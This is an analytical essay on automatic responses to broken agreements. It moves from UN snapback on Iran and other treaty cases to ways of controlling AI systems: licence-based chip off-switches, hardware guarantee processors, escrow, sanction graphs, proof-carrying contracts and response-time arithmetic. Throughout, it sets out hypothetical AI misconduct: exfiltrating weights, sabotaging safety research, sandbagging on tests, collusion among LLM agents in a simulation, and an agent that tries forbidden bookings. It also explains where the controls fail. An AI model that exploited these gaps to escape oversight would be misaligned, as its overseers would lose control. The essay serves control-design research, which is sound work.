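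The design of snapback probably added to the delay. A participant could restore all six resolutions or none of them. Using snapback would also release Iran from the agreement, since the resolution records Iran's warning that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments. The E3 could use it only once. A government under these constraints has good reason to hold the threat in reserve, even while the breach grows. Schelling's advice to divide a threat into small steps would have suited this case well. Participants might have restored one restriction for each limit that Iran exceeded.

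The E3 finally acted because the mechanism was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the agreement took formal effect. To use it, they had to act at least 30 days before then, and they sent their notification 51 days before. In the August letter they wrote that they could not let the Council's decisions lapse without a verifiable agreement in their place. By then Iran had been in breach for six years, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites two months earlier, outside the agreement's procedures.

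Iran had also secured much of its gain by the time sanctions were restored. The sanctions could still punish Iran by making trade more difficult, but they could not reverse its enrichment or take away what its engineers had learned.

The 30-day window did have some use. Iran signed an inspection agreement twelve days after the notification, when doing so might still stop the sanctions. A known deadline can produce a concession that years of open-ended warnings have not. In this case, the E3 found the concession too vague to justify giving up the threat of sanctions.

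### Are the sanctions in force?

Russia, China and Iran maintain that snapback never took place. In their view, Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, permanently ending the UN sanctions.

Much of their case rests on the agreement's dispute procedure. A complaint goes first to a Joint Commission of the parties for 15 days, then to their foreign ministers for another 15. An advisory board may give a non-binding opinion, which the commission considers for up to five days. They argue that a participant must complete these steps before going to the Security Council, and that the E3 never did. They add that the agreement is an annex to Resolution 2231, so paragraph 11 of the resolution cannot be read without it. Sedehi points out that the E3 had once used the same argument against Iran, when Iran cited the American withdrawal to justify its own breaches.

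The E3 reply that they opened the procedure in January 2020 and pursued it far beyond the required period. The record partly supports them. Sedehi writes that the Joint Commission never convened after the referral, but Beutin and colleagues list a meeting on 26 February 2020 that resulted from it, and three more that year, including a meeting of ministers. Beutin and colleagues mention no opinion from the advisory board, so the parties can still argue about whether the meetings amounted to the procedure the agreement describes.

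Russia, China and Iran also object that the E3 had themselves broken the agreement by going along with American sanctions, keeping some of their own, and failing to deliver the trade that Iran had been promised. They argue that a party that disowns its obligations cannot claim the rights that go with them. The E3 answer that they kept UN sanctions relief in place for years despite Iran's breaches and set up a special channel, INSTEX, to support trade. Sedehi notes that the International Court of Justice has been wary of arguments that a claimant must have "clean hands", and thinks Russia, China and Iran would do better to appeal to reciprocity and good faith.

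Iran also accuses the E3 of acting in bad faith in September 2025. Its foreign minister told the Council that the Cairo agreement had addressed European concerns about inspections, and that American pressure had undone an understanding he had reached with his French counterpart.

The E3's case rests on the wording of the resolution. Paragraph 11 requires a notification by a participant and does not mention the dispute procedure. The E3 were still participants, whereas the United States arguably was not in 2020. The Council voted, the draft failed, and paragraph 12 sets out the consequences. This is the stronger reading, although the agreement itself requires a complainant to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute procedure. A duty to describe those efforts is weaker than a duty to complete every stage.

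No court has settled the question, and each side acts on its own answer. The dispute continued at a Security Council meeting on 9 June 2026, according to UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026), a machine-made record of the meeting. Russia said that the sanctions committee "ceased to exist in 2015", while France called the committee's return an objective reality. The Council had to vote on whether to hold the meeting, and approved it by eleven votes to two. Iran's deputy ambassador was still arguing in December 2026 that the resolution and all its obligations had expired, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects politically motivated claims over nuclear program at UN Security Council* (2026), a report by an Iranian state broadcaster.

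The dispute has practical effects because someone has to administer the sanctions. The restored resolutions provide for a committee of all fifteen Council members to add names to the sanctions list, grant exemptions and examine violations. The committee works by consensus, so Russia and China can block any decision, including a meeting's agenda. They blocked its quarterly report in June 2026, although the United States described the text as entirely factual. In September, Massoud (2026) reported in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* that the committee had neither a chair nor a panel of experts.

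A week later the United States proposed renewing the panel's mandate. Eleven members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Under Resolution 2231, no veto could block the return of sanctions, but a permanent member could still veto later decisions needed to enforce them.

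Governments that want to apply the sanctions can do so despite the legal dispute. The European Union restored its own measures within two days of the UN deadline. Other governments can cite the dispute as a reason to do nothing, and Sedehi expects many of them to.

### What happened to the inspections

Iran treated snapback as releasing it from the agreement. It cited the dispute clause as grounds for ending all transparency measures that went beyond its basic obligations, and in November 2025 it declared the Cairo agreement void after the IAEA's governing board passed a critical resolution. The Congressional Research Service reports that inspections now rest only on Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement, a standing obligation under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The safeguards agreement gives inspectors less access than the 2015 agreement did.

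In practice Iran does not allow even that much. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report from November 2026. Inspectors had not been inside the bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. They visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026, but they could not verify the whereabouts or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which the IAEA should check every month under its guidelines. They also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared just before the war.

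After Israel and the United States bombed Iran again in February 2026, Iran told the IAEA that it would not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. Western governments do not accept this explanation. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that at a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

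Snapback is only partly responsible for the loss of inspection access in Iran. Iran had stopped the nuclear agreement's special monitoring in February 2021, more than four years before snapback, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors after the bombing of June 2025. Because there were two rounds of air strikes in the same period, nobody can say how much access Iran would have allowed if the sanctions had not returned. But snapback gave the E3 no new way to monitor Iran, and it removed the chance to avoid sanctions, which had been Iran's main reason to accept the Cairo agreement.

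If monitoring exists only because an agreement with an AI provides for it, a remedy that ends the agreement may also end the monitoring when people most need it. The agreement's designers could avoid this by providing for the monitoring separately, as the safeguards agreement was meant to do for Iran.

### Breach does not end a treaty

Snapback is unusual. Under ordinary treaty law, an injured state that wants to end a treaty because of a breach has to take every step itself. Under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a treaty between two states commits a "material breach", the other may invoke it as a ground for ending or suspending the treaty. A breach is material if it repudiates the treaty without justification or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose.

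The word "entitles" means that the treaty continues to bind both sides until the injured party exercises its right. The conditions are stricter for a treaty among many states, and ending it altogether requires the agreement of every party except the one in breach.

Article 65 also requires the injured state to notify the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why. It must then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency, and may go ahead if nobody objects. If another party objects, they must seek a settlement by negotiation, mediation, arbitration or similar means, so the violator can slow the response simply by denying the breach. Under Article 45, an injured state that hesitates too long may also lose its right to terminate, if its conduct shows that it has accepted the treaty's continuation.

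The International Court of Justice applied the rules on ending a treaty for breach strictly in 1997. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary abandoned its share of the work, and Czechoslovakia prepared to divert the river on its own territory. In May 1992 Hungary announced that the treaty would end six days later. The court held that this was premature because Czechoslovakia had not yet diverted the river, which was the breach Hungary complained of. The court found that both states had broken the treaty but that it was still in force.

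If every breach ended a treaty automatically, a state that regretted its promises could escape them by breaking one. The law therefore lets the injured party decide whether to end the treaty, since it may prefer to hold the violator to it.

### The end of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty illustrates this choice. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and later made its own accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire cruise missiles.

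The United States did not move to end the treaty until more than four years after its finding. On 4 December 2018, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. When the deadline passed, the United States suspended its obligations and gave the six months' notice of withdrawal that the treaty required. Russia immediately suspended its obligations too. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

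About five years passed between the public finding and the end of the treaty. The notice period took six months of that and deliberation took nearly all the rest, which is similar to the proportions for snapback. Both agreements fixed the length of the last stage but let the injured party decide when to begin.

The end of the treaty probably did not punish Russia much. By American and NATO accounts, Russia had already deployed several battalions of the forbidden missile. It could now build more openly. The United States had no comparable weapon ready and carried out its first test sixteen days after the treaty ended. Russia did lose its legal protection against new American missiles, which could seriously harm it in time. American officials also wanted to leave because the treaty kept them from matching China, which had never signed it and had built a large force of such missiles. Their decision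 is therefore weak evidence that a government will end a treaty purely to punish a breach.

### The Swiss guillotine clause

Switzerland and the European Union signed seven agreements in 1999 that include a consequence requiring no further decision. The agreements gave Switzerland, which is not an EU member, access to much of the EU's market. They cover the free movement of people, technical barriers to trade, public procurement, agriculture, air transport, land transport and research. The EU cared most about free movement and feared that the Swiss would drop that agreement and keep the ones they liked, so the parties tied the seven together. Under what the Swiss call the guillotine clause, if either side gives notice to end any of the agreements, all seven cease to apply six months later.

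The trigger is a formal notice, which is easy to establish and requires no interpretation. Once a party has sent it, the other six agreements end as well, without any further decision or official finding. A breach alone does not trigger the clause. If Switzerland had imposed immigration quotas in breach of the free movement agreement without giving notice, the EU would still have had to choose between tolerating the quotas and giving notice itself.

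The clause faced its main test after 9 February 2014, when 50.3% of Swiss voters approved an initiative "against mass immigration". The initiative wrote annual immigration quotas into the constitution and gave the government three years to renegotiate any treaty that conflicted with them. The EU refused to renegotiate free movement. It also applied discretionary pressure outside the clause, restricting Swiss participation in its research programme when Switzerland declined to sign a protocol extending free movement to Croatia.

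The Swiss government now had to choose between the quotas and the seven agreements. Two studies it commissioned estimated in 2015 that losing the agreements would lower national output by 2035, by 7.1% according to BAK Basel and 4.9% according to Ecoplan, both consultancies. In December 2016 parliament passed a law that implemented the initiative without quotas. Instead, the law gave registered job seekers in Switzerland early access to vacancies in occupations with high unemployment, a measure the EU could accept. The government ratified the Croatian protocol on the same day, and Switzerland regained full access to the research programme.

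Opponents of free movement then proposed an initiative to end the agreement, either by negotiation within a year or, if that failed, by giving notice. The government campaigned against it, arguing mainly that the other six agreements would end too. In September 2020 voters rejected the initiative by 61.7% to 38.3%.

Nobody used the guillotine clause in those six years, which is consistent with it having worked as a deterrent. Other factors may have contributed, because the EU was also withholding research cooperation, and some voters who disliked quotas would have rejected them anyway. Still, because of the clause, the Swiss voted on free movement knowing what they would lose by giving notice, instead of having to guess how the EU would react.

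### When ending an agreement punishes

Under the guillotine clause, the EU would also lose all seven agreements if it gave notice. The clause restrained Switzerland because Switzerland had much more to lose. The EU bought about half of Switzerland's exports, while Switzerland bought less than a tenth of the EU's exports to non-members.

Let *b* be what the party in breach would lose if the agreement ended, and *i* what the injured party would lose. Ending the agreement works as a punishment only when

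*b* > *i*

If termination would hurt the injured party more than the violator, the violator can break the agreement and dare the injured party to respond. Making termination automatic would then remove the injured party's hesitation, but the injured party would still suffer the larger loss. To deter a breach, the violator's loss, *b*, must also exceed what it gains by breaching.

Both losses depend on what the agreement is still worth after the breach. By 2025 American sanctions had already deprived Iran of most of the trade it had hoped for, so the return of UN sanctions was a weaker punishment than it would have been in 2017. The E3 also had less to lose by ending the agreement, since Iran was by then ignoring nearly all of the limits they wanted to preserve.

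Suppose an AI agrees to do safety research that humans value at 60 a month, in return for computing time that the AI values at 40. If the AI breaks a promise and the agreement ends, it loses 40 a month and humans lose 60. Now suppose humans provide only part of the computing time they owe as the work proceeds, and hold the rest as a deposit that the AI forfeits if its breach ends the agreement. Once the deposit is large enough, the AI has more to lose than humans do. But the AI would lose little if the breach let it take what it wants without human help.

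## How could an automatic response to an AI's breach be built?

Snapback restored the sanctions on Iran without a new vote to impose them, but governments still had to decide to send a letter. Designers who want to remove that decision too can use an evidence-triggered response, which starts when a machine detects a sign of breach, or lapse by default, in which the AI depends on a permission that ends unless someone renews it. Under lapse by default, the response can happen without any sign of breach.

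### Acting on evidence or on silence

A program that cuts an AI's network access when outgoing traffic passes a limit is an evidence-triggered design. It works only if people foresaw the breach well enough to choose a sign of it, the sensor records that sign, and the command reaches the switch. If any of these fails, the AI keeps its access. The failure is also hard to notice, because the log shows no alerts whether the sensor is broken or the AI is behaving well.

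In a lapse design, the AI's network access might end every midnight unless an engineer signs for another day. A broken connection then ends the access instead of preserving it. The design works only if the AI needs the access and cannot forge the signature. Nobody has to decide to punish the AI, but somebody still has to notice the breach and withhold the signature. A breach can therefore continue if the engineer signs every day out of habit. The design will also sometimes stop a compliant AI because the engineer is ill or the signing system is down.

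Designers can combine the two approaches by making each renewal depend on evidence of good behaviour. If the engineer is allowed to sign only after receiving a complete and normal traffic log, an AI that disables the sensor loses its access.

The Iran agreement could have worked this way, with sanctions relief expiring every year unless the Security Council renewed it. No European government would then have had to send a letter to start restoring sanctions. But Iran could have lost its relief in any year when the Council was deadlocked, even if Iran had kept to the agreement, and it might have refused to sign on those terms.

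### An off-switch that needs no signal

The most detailed lapse designs concern computer chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building a lapse mechanism into AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large models, so that regulators or groups of states can control stolen or diverted chips. Such chips may be in an unknown location, behind shielding and without an internet connection, so nobody can reliably send them an "off" signal. They therefore have to stop unless they receive permission to continue.

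The permission is a compute licence, and it works as follows:

1. A small circuit on the chip, called a security block, generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The security block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its stored allowance.
4. The allowance falls by one with each operation that the block authorises.
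5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the part of the chip it controls.

The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a chip without a licence does nothing. Because each licence fits only one random number, the owner cannot use it twice.

Each chip would contain thousands of these blocks, each controlling something simple but essential, such as adding numbers or routing data. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, whereas attackers in computer security usually need to succeed only once.

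If the authoriser stops issuing licences, the chip can run only until it uses up its remaining allowance. Suppose a chip performs one million counted operations an hour, and the authoriser restores its allowance to 24 million every 12 hours. An AI that breaks its agreement just after a renewal can run for another 24 hours, even if the authoriser learns of the breach immediately. The table compares this with shorter licences.

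| Allowance after renewal | Time between renewals | Longest run after licences stop | Outage a compliant chip is sure to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 million operations | 12 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| 2 million operations | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 100,000 operations | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |

Shorter licences give tighter control but are more likely to stop a compliant AI by accident. A six-hour network failure would stop the chip under either of the shorter licences, but not under the longest. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore contact by satellite or by carrying storage devices to the chips. That may work for controlling stolen chips, but it would be far too slow against an AI that could copy its weights in an hour.

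The allowance is also measured in operations, not hours, so a chip running at a tenth of its normal speed could stretch a 24-hour allowance over ten days. It would do no more computing in total, but some breaches depend more on time than on computation.

The keys that sign the licences are the main weakness outside the chip. Anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and if every copy were lost, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to sign together. The design does not specify who those parties should be or how they should decide. In an agreement with an AI, these parties would be the certifier, and withholding a licence would amount to declaring a breach.

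This kind of off-switch stops a chip, not a particular AI. One model may run on thousands of chips that also serve other customers, and a copy on a chip without security blocks would keep running.

### Rules that stay in force on their own

An embedded off-switch checks only whether a chip has a licence, not what the chip is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a device, called a flexHEG, that can check both. It adds a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and everything outside it and can read all the data and instructions going in and out. The owner can use this processor just to prove claims about the AI chip's work, such as how much computation went into training a model. The processor can also enforce rules, for example by blocking a very large training run that has no licence.

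Once the rules are in place, the processor applies them without anyone deciding each case. The power to change the rules could belong to the chip's owner alone or to a group of states that must agree on any change. If those states could no longer agree, the processor would keep applying the last version they had approved.

However, the rules do not last indefinitely without new approval. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could block the chip unless its owner regularly installs an update, perhaps every three months. This is another case of lapse by default, so a long enough dispute over the next update would stop every chip. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a baseline set of rules for the chip to fall back on, which would also serve as a bill of rights. A baseline could include uses no later update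 could forbid. This might let people promise an AI computing time that they could not later take back.

A sealed enclosure surrounds both chips. If someone tries to open it, a sensor triggers the erasure of all secret information, including the key the device uses to sign its claims. The response can also include blowing many microscopic fuses, which permanently disables the AI chip. This evidence-triggered response has a very narrow trigger. It is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely, which stops an intruder from using it to destroy a data centre's chips but also stops people from using it to shut down an AI.

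Parties that distrust each other also need to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, with the device locking down if the two disagree. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, and check that tampering really does disable them. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of testing at least one would be

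1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

It would be about 95% for 3,000 compromised devices. A few would probably get through, and Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a powerful model may require compromising only one device.

A guarantee processor is best suited to promises about quantities it can measure. It can count operations or check a licence, but a count of operations does not reveal whether an AI is sabotaging safety research. The processor could require a model to pass an automated test before training continues, but Petrie and colleagues call it "a very difficult open problem" to make such tests work on models trained to underperform on them.

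### How close the hardware is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware and rates each as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires research and development" or "speculative". "Requires research and development" means that a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

Embedded off-switches and flexHEGs both receive that rating. Remote disablement gets the same rating technically but is politically speculative, because few states would accept a foreign power being able to switch off their chips. Systems that require several parties to sign before a training run can start are also speculative. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another 4 years. A project started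 in 2026 would therefore finish between about 2031 and 2034.

In an earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) were more hopeful about part of this. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version of a flexHEG in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips, which would avoid the long wait for new chips to replace old ones. But they also wrote that most of the mechanisms they studied needed years of research first.

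Cloud companies have simpler controls, which Ansari rates as currently deployable. They can suspend a customer's account or limit its access to chips, and they could trigger a suspension automatically. An expired chip licence need not stop the chip completely. Ansari describes one proposal in which the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance, similar to a commercial scheme in which Intel charges customers to unlock processor features.

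Cutting the electricity may be the most dependable remedy. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include kill-switches in the hardware. They argue that if all the chips are in monitored facilities, complete shutdown is a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. More sophisticated controls would make a complete shutdown necessary less often and let permitted work continue. The argument assumes that people know where the chips are and that the operator still obeys them.

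### Payment that the AI can forfeit

Unlike hardware controls, which take away something the AI already has, an escrow arrangement withholds something it hopes to get. Under Redwood Research's proposal, the AI forfeits the money in escrow if people later discover a breach. It may spend part of the money early if they can partly confirm that it is keeping the deal.

In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) suggests that the developer sign separate contracts with several people the AI trusts, because an AI cannot sue for unpaid money. Each person would publicly recommend that AIs work for the developer. The developer would owe that person a payment if the AI complied and if the AI would spend the money acceptably. Each person would promise the AI to use the money as it wished. No court would enforce that promise, but if the developer failed to pay, these people could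 sue the developer for breaking an ordinary contract.

The people in this scheme might be tempted to keep the money. A commenter on Nardo's post proposed that an escrow agent hold it instead, while the trusted people judge only whether the AI has met the conditions. A program on a blockchain could then send the money either to a fixed account or back to the developer. However, the developer would have to put up the money immediately.

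How well forfeiture deters a breach depends on how far the AI trusts people to pay. Let *V* be the value of the payment to the AI, *t* the probability it gives to receiving the payment if no one finds a breach, *q* the chance that a breach comes to light before payment, and *G* the gain from breaking the deal. The AI expects *tV* if it complies and *G* + (1 − *q*)*tV* if it does not. It therefore complies when

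*qtV* > *G*

Suppose the payment is worth 100 to the AI and a breach has an 80% chance of being discovered. If the AI is certain that people will pay, forfeiture deters any breach worth less than 80. If it thinks they are only 50% likely to pay, the limit falls to 40, and if it does not believe they will pay at all, the limit is zero.

That belief is hard to create. A developer that controls everything an AI reads could show it a forged contract, and Nardo concedes in the comments that there is no clever solution. An AI that can explore the internet and talk to people on video calls would be harder to fool but also harder to monitor.

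The gain from a breach may also outgrow the payment. *Demonstrating Restraint (2026)* considers the United States using escrow to back a promise of restraint in developing AI. It warns that a sum that seems very large today might be trivial to a country with powerful AI, and that such a country might be able to steal the deposit back. Both problems would apply to a powerful AI that made a deposit. The two sides may also have too little to trade. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives a less than 80% chance that there is a large and clearly recognisable range of terms that suits both sides.

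Designers also have to decide what happens if nobody judges whether the AI complied. In the proposals by Redwood Research and Nardo, the AI receives the money only after someone confirms that it complied, so an undecided case favours the developer and gives it a reason to delay. The contract could instead pay the AI on a fixed date unless someone proved a breach. That would make the promise more believable to the AI, but it would reward an AI whose breach people failed to discover in time.

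Rights could be part of the payment too. An escrow agent can hold money or prepaid computing time and release it later, but legal status has to be granted by a government, which might change its mind.

### Fixed sanctions for observed acts

Escrow postpones judgement, sometimes for years. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose imposing sanctions as soon as a program detects a forbidden act. Their system is for groups of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. They call its central part a governance graph.

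The graph shows the standings an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. In one version, an agent in good standing is "active". A violation moves it to "warning", and further violations move it to "fined" and then "suspended". A public document, the manifest, lists the forbidden acts and the sanction for each. A program called the Oracle acts as the certifier by comparing public records, such as prices and messages, with the manifest. When it finds a violation, another program, the Controller, moves the agent to its new standing and imposes the sanction. Neither program needs information about the agent's motives.

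A warning may also expire after a period of good behaviour, and a fined agent can earn credits towards full standing. The gradual steps follow Schelling's advice about dividing a threat, and they make a mistaken sanction less harmful. But Pierucci and colleagues expect that a system may need to go straight to suspension where delay would permit irreversible harm. Copying a model's weights would be such a case.

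They show that if the Oracle catches every violation, an agent does best by complying when the sanction exceeds the most it could gain from a violation. A companion study, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), allows for missed violations. The sanction then has to be heavier, because the agent might escape it.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the system in a simulated market. Two AI firms repeatedly chose how much to produce of two goods, and both could raise their profits if each specialised in one good and left the other to its rival. The study used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matched and mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each of three sets of rules.

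| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written prohibition in the firms' instructions | No reliable improvement |
| Governance graph with sanctions | 5.6% |

The average collusion score fell from 3.1 without rules to 1.8 with the governance graph, on a scale where 0 means no evidence of collusion, 2 means moderate and 4 means severe, so the firms still colluded to some extent.

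The experiment is good evidence that these models responded to sanctions when a bare prohibition had little effect. It is weaker evidence about an AI with more at stake, because the firms could lose only simulated money and the test gave them no way to attack the Oracle. The firms also received a notice every round about their standing and the penalties, so the reminders may have contributed to the effect.

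### Refusing an act instead of punishing it

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, prefer to prevent breaches. They argue that compensation cannot undo every harm, and that legal obligations would not by themselves give an AI agent a reason to care about breaking them.

In this system, the agent runs inside a sealed program called the Airlock and can act on the world only through a fixed set of tools. To use one, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, so the agent cannot substitute something easier. It then checks the proof and runs the action only if the proof is correct. Finding a proof may be difficult, but the untrusted agent has to do that work, and the Airlock can easily check the result.

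The agent must prove that every situation the action might produce, according to the tool's description, satisfies the contract. If the agent cannot see some facts, the proof must hold whatever those facts are. It must also allow for changes that may happen while the Airlock is checking the proof.

In the main example, a family contracts with a travel agency to have its AI agent book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so both sides agree in advance on an AI model and instructions to produce the ratings. The Airlock holds the passport and a separate €300 fee for the agency.

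The agent in the example is dishonest. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so the proof fails. The hotel then receives a rating of 5, and requesting the rating again returns the same number. The agent books a hotel rated 8 for €900. It could now prove that another booking of up to €1,100 stays within the budget, but not one of €1,200. The agent then receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unfamiliar address, and the Airlock blocks the attempt. It also blocks the agent from collecting the fee before the visa arrives. Once the trip is booked and the visa granted, the agent can prove that it has finished, and the Airlock pays the €300 without asking the family.

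If the consulate refuses the visa, or the agent does not finish within 30 days, the Airlock ends the contract and refunds the fee. The deadline, a form of lapse by default, protects the family from an agent that does nothing, which refusing forbidden acts cannot do.

A refusal comes before any breach has occurred, so there is nothing to detect or punish, and the response gap does not arise. But this holds only for actions that pass through the Airlock. If an AI found another way to act on the world, the contract's only penalty would be to withhold whatever the Airlock still held. Designers would therefore want an automatic response to breach as well.

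Ciliberto and colleagues have proved that the contract's conditions hold even if the agent is malicious, provided that the checker and the Airlock work properly and the descriptions of the tools are accurate. They have published their code and computer-checked proofs. The parties also have to express what they mean in the contract, which is easier for a budget than for a promise "not to undermine oversight". They could leave interpreting such a promise to an agreed AI model, as in the hotel ratings, but the guarantee would then depend on the model's judgement.

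Of the designs compared in the table, only suspending cloud access is widely used, and companies usually decide when to do it rather than relying on an automatic trigger.

| Design | Trigger | Certifier | Remedy | Can it be reversed? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud suspension | Breach of the provider's terms | Cloud company | Loss of access to chips | Yes, by restoring the account | In use |
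| Embedded off-switch | Allowance reaches zero | Authoriser, by withholding a licence | Chip halts | Yes, with a new licence | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEG rules | Forbidden use or missed update | Guarantee processor | Blocks the task or the chip | Usually, by complying or updating | Needs research and development |
| Sealed enclosure | Attempt to open it | Tamper sensor | Erases secrets and may disable the chip | No, if the fuses blow | Needs research and development |
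| Escrow | Finding of breach, or no finding of compliance | Trustees or other trusted people | AI loses the payment | Only until the money goes back | Small payment trials |
| Governance graph | Public evidence of a forbidden act | Oracle | Warning, fine or suspension | Yes, through good behaviour | Tested in simulated markets |
| Proof-carrying contract: refusal | No valid proof | Proof checker | Action does not run | Yes, with a valid proof | Early code published |
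| Proof-carrying contract: deadline | Time runs out | Airlock | Contract ends and the client gets a refund | Only by a new contract | Early code published |

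## Which delays does automation remove?

Automation shortens only the time between detecting a breach and carrying out the remedy. Whether this matters depends on how quickly the party in breach benefits from it.

### An example in hours

The term *c* in the response-gap inequality covers people confirming that the alarm is genuine and then deciding how to respond.

Suppose the AI that promised not to copy its weights out of the data centre starts doing so, and the traffic monitor raises the alarm after 6 hours. Engineers take 24 hours to rule out an innocent explanation, such as a backup. Managers take another 72 hours to agree to cut off the AI's network access, and technicians need 2 hours to do it. The table uses these invented figures and assumes that automated steps take no time.

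| Arrangement | Detection | Confirmation | Decision | Execution | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People confirm and decide | 6 | 24 | 72 | 2 | 104 |
| People confirm, response fixed in advance | 6 | 24 | 0 | 2 | 32 |
| Machine acts on the alarm | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Full automation brings the remedy forward by 96 hours, but this changes the outcome only if the AI would secure its gain between 8 and 104 hours after the breach begins. An AI that finished copying in 5 hours would succeed despite the automatic response, although fear of a later penalty might deter it from trying. If copying took 200 hours, the managers would have time to stop it themselves.

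Automating only the decision saves 72 of the 96 hours and still lets engineers check the alarm, but breaches that take between 8 and 32 hours to achieve their aim still succeed. To stop those too, the developer has to let the machine act on an unconfirmed alarm. If the traffic was a backup, the AI loses its access before anyone finds out. A program could compare the traffic with the backup schedule in seconds, but it would recognise only the innocent explanations its designers had thought of. How much this matters depends on how often the alarm is wrong and how much harm a mistake does.

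### What moves the limits

The lower limit of 8 hours is the time taken by detection and execution together. A monitor that raised the alarm after 1 hour would reduce the lower limit to 3 hours and the upper limit from 104 hours to 99. In a lapse design, execution lasts until the AI's current licence runs out, so a 24-hour licence could raise the lower limit to 30 hours.

When detection is slow, automation shortens the total delay only slightly. An AI that quietly sabotages safety research might go unnoticed for 60 days (1,440 hours). With the other steps unchanged, people would respond after 1,538 hours and a machine after 1,442, about 6% sooner.

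People can lower the upper limit without automation. If the developer gave one on-call officer the authority to act within 4 hours of confirmation, the total would fall from 104 hours to 36, and fixing the decision in advance would then save only those 4 hours. By contrast, European governments took more than six years to invoke snapback against Iran. With delays that long, automation could matter for almost any breach that takes longer to complete than the automatic response.

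The developer can also slow down the breach by capping the connection speed. Suppose the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes. Over a connection that carries 500 gigabytes an hour, the AI could copy them in 4 hours, too fast for any of the three arrangements. A cap of 50 gigabytes an hour would stretch this to 40 hours, enough time for an automatic response but not for the managers. At 10 gigabytes an hour, copying would take 200 hours, and the managers would have time to respond. Unlike an alarm, the cap cannot misfire, but it slows legitimate work every day.

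### How fast AI systems now act

The most relevant clock-time measurements come from hacking tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security than those in earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

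The table compares the times reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) with the three arrangements from the example. It treats breaking into the network as the whole breach.

| Result | Hours | Machine acts on the alarm (8 hours) | People confirm only (32 hours) | People confirm and decide (104 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest run | 5.3 | Too late | Too late | Too late |
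| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 | In time | Too late | Too late |
| GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 | In time | In time | Too late |

The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so money would hardly limit how often an attacker could try.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Defenders might have noticed the attack early or slowed it down. Most breaches that matter also involve more than a break-in, since an AI trying to escape would still have to copy its weights and find chips to run on. But an AI already working inside a developer's data centre may begin with access that an outside attacker would need hours to gain.

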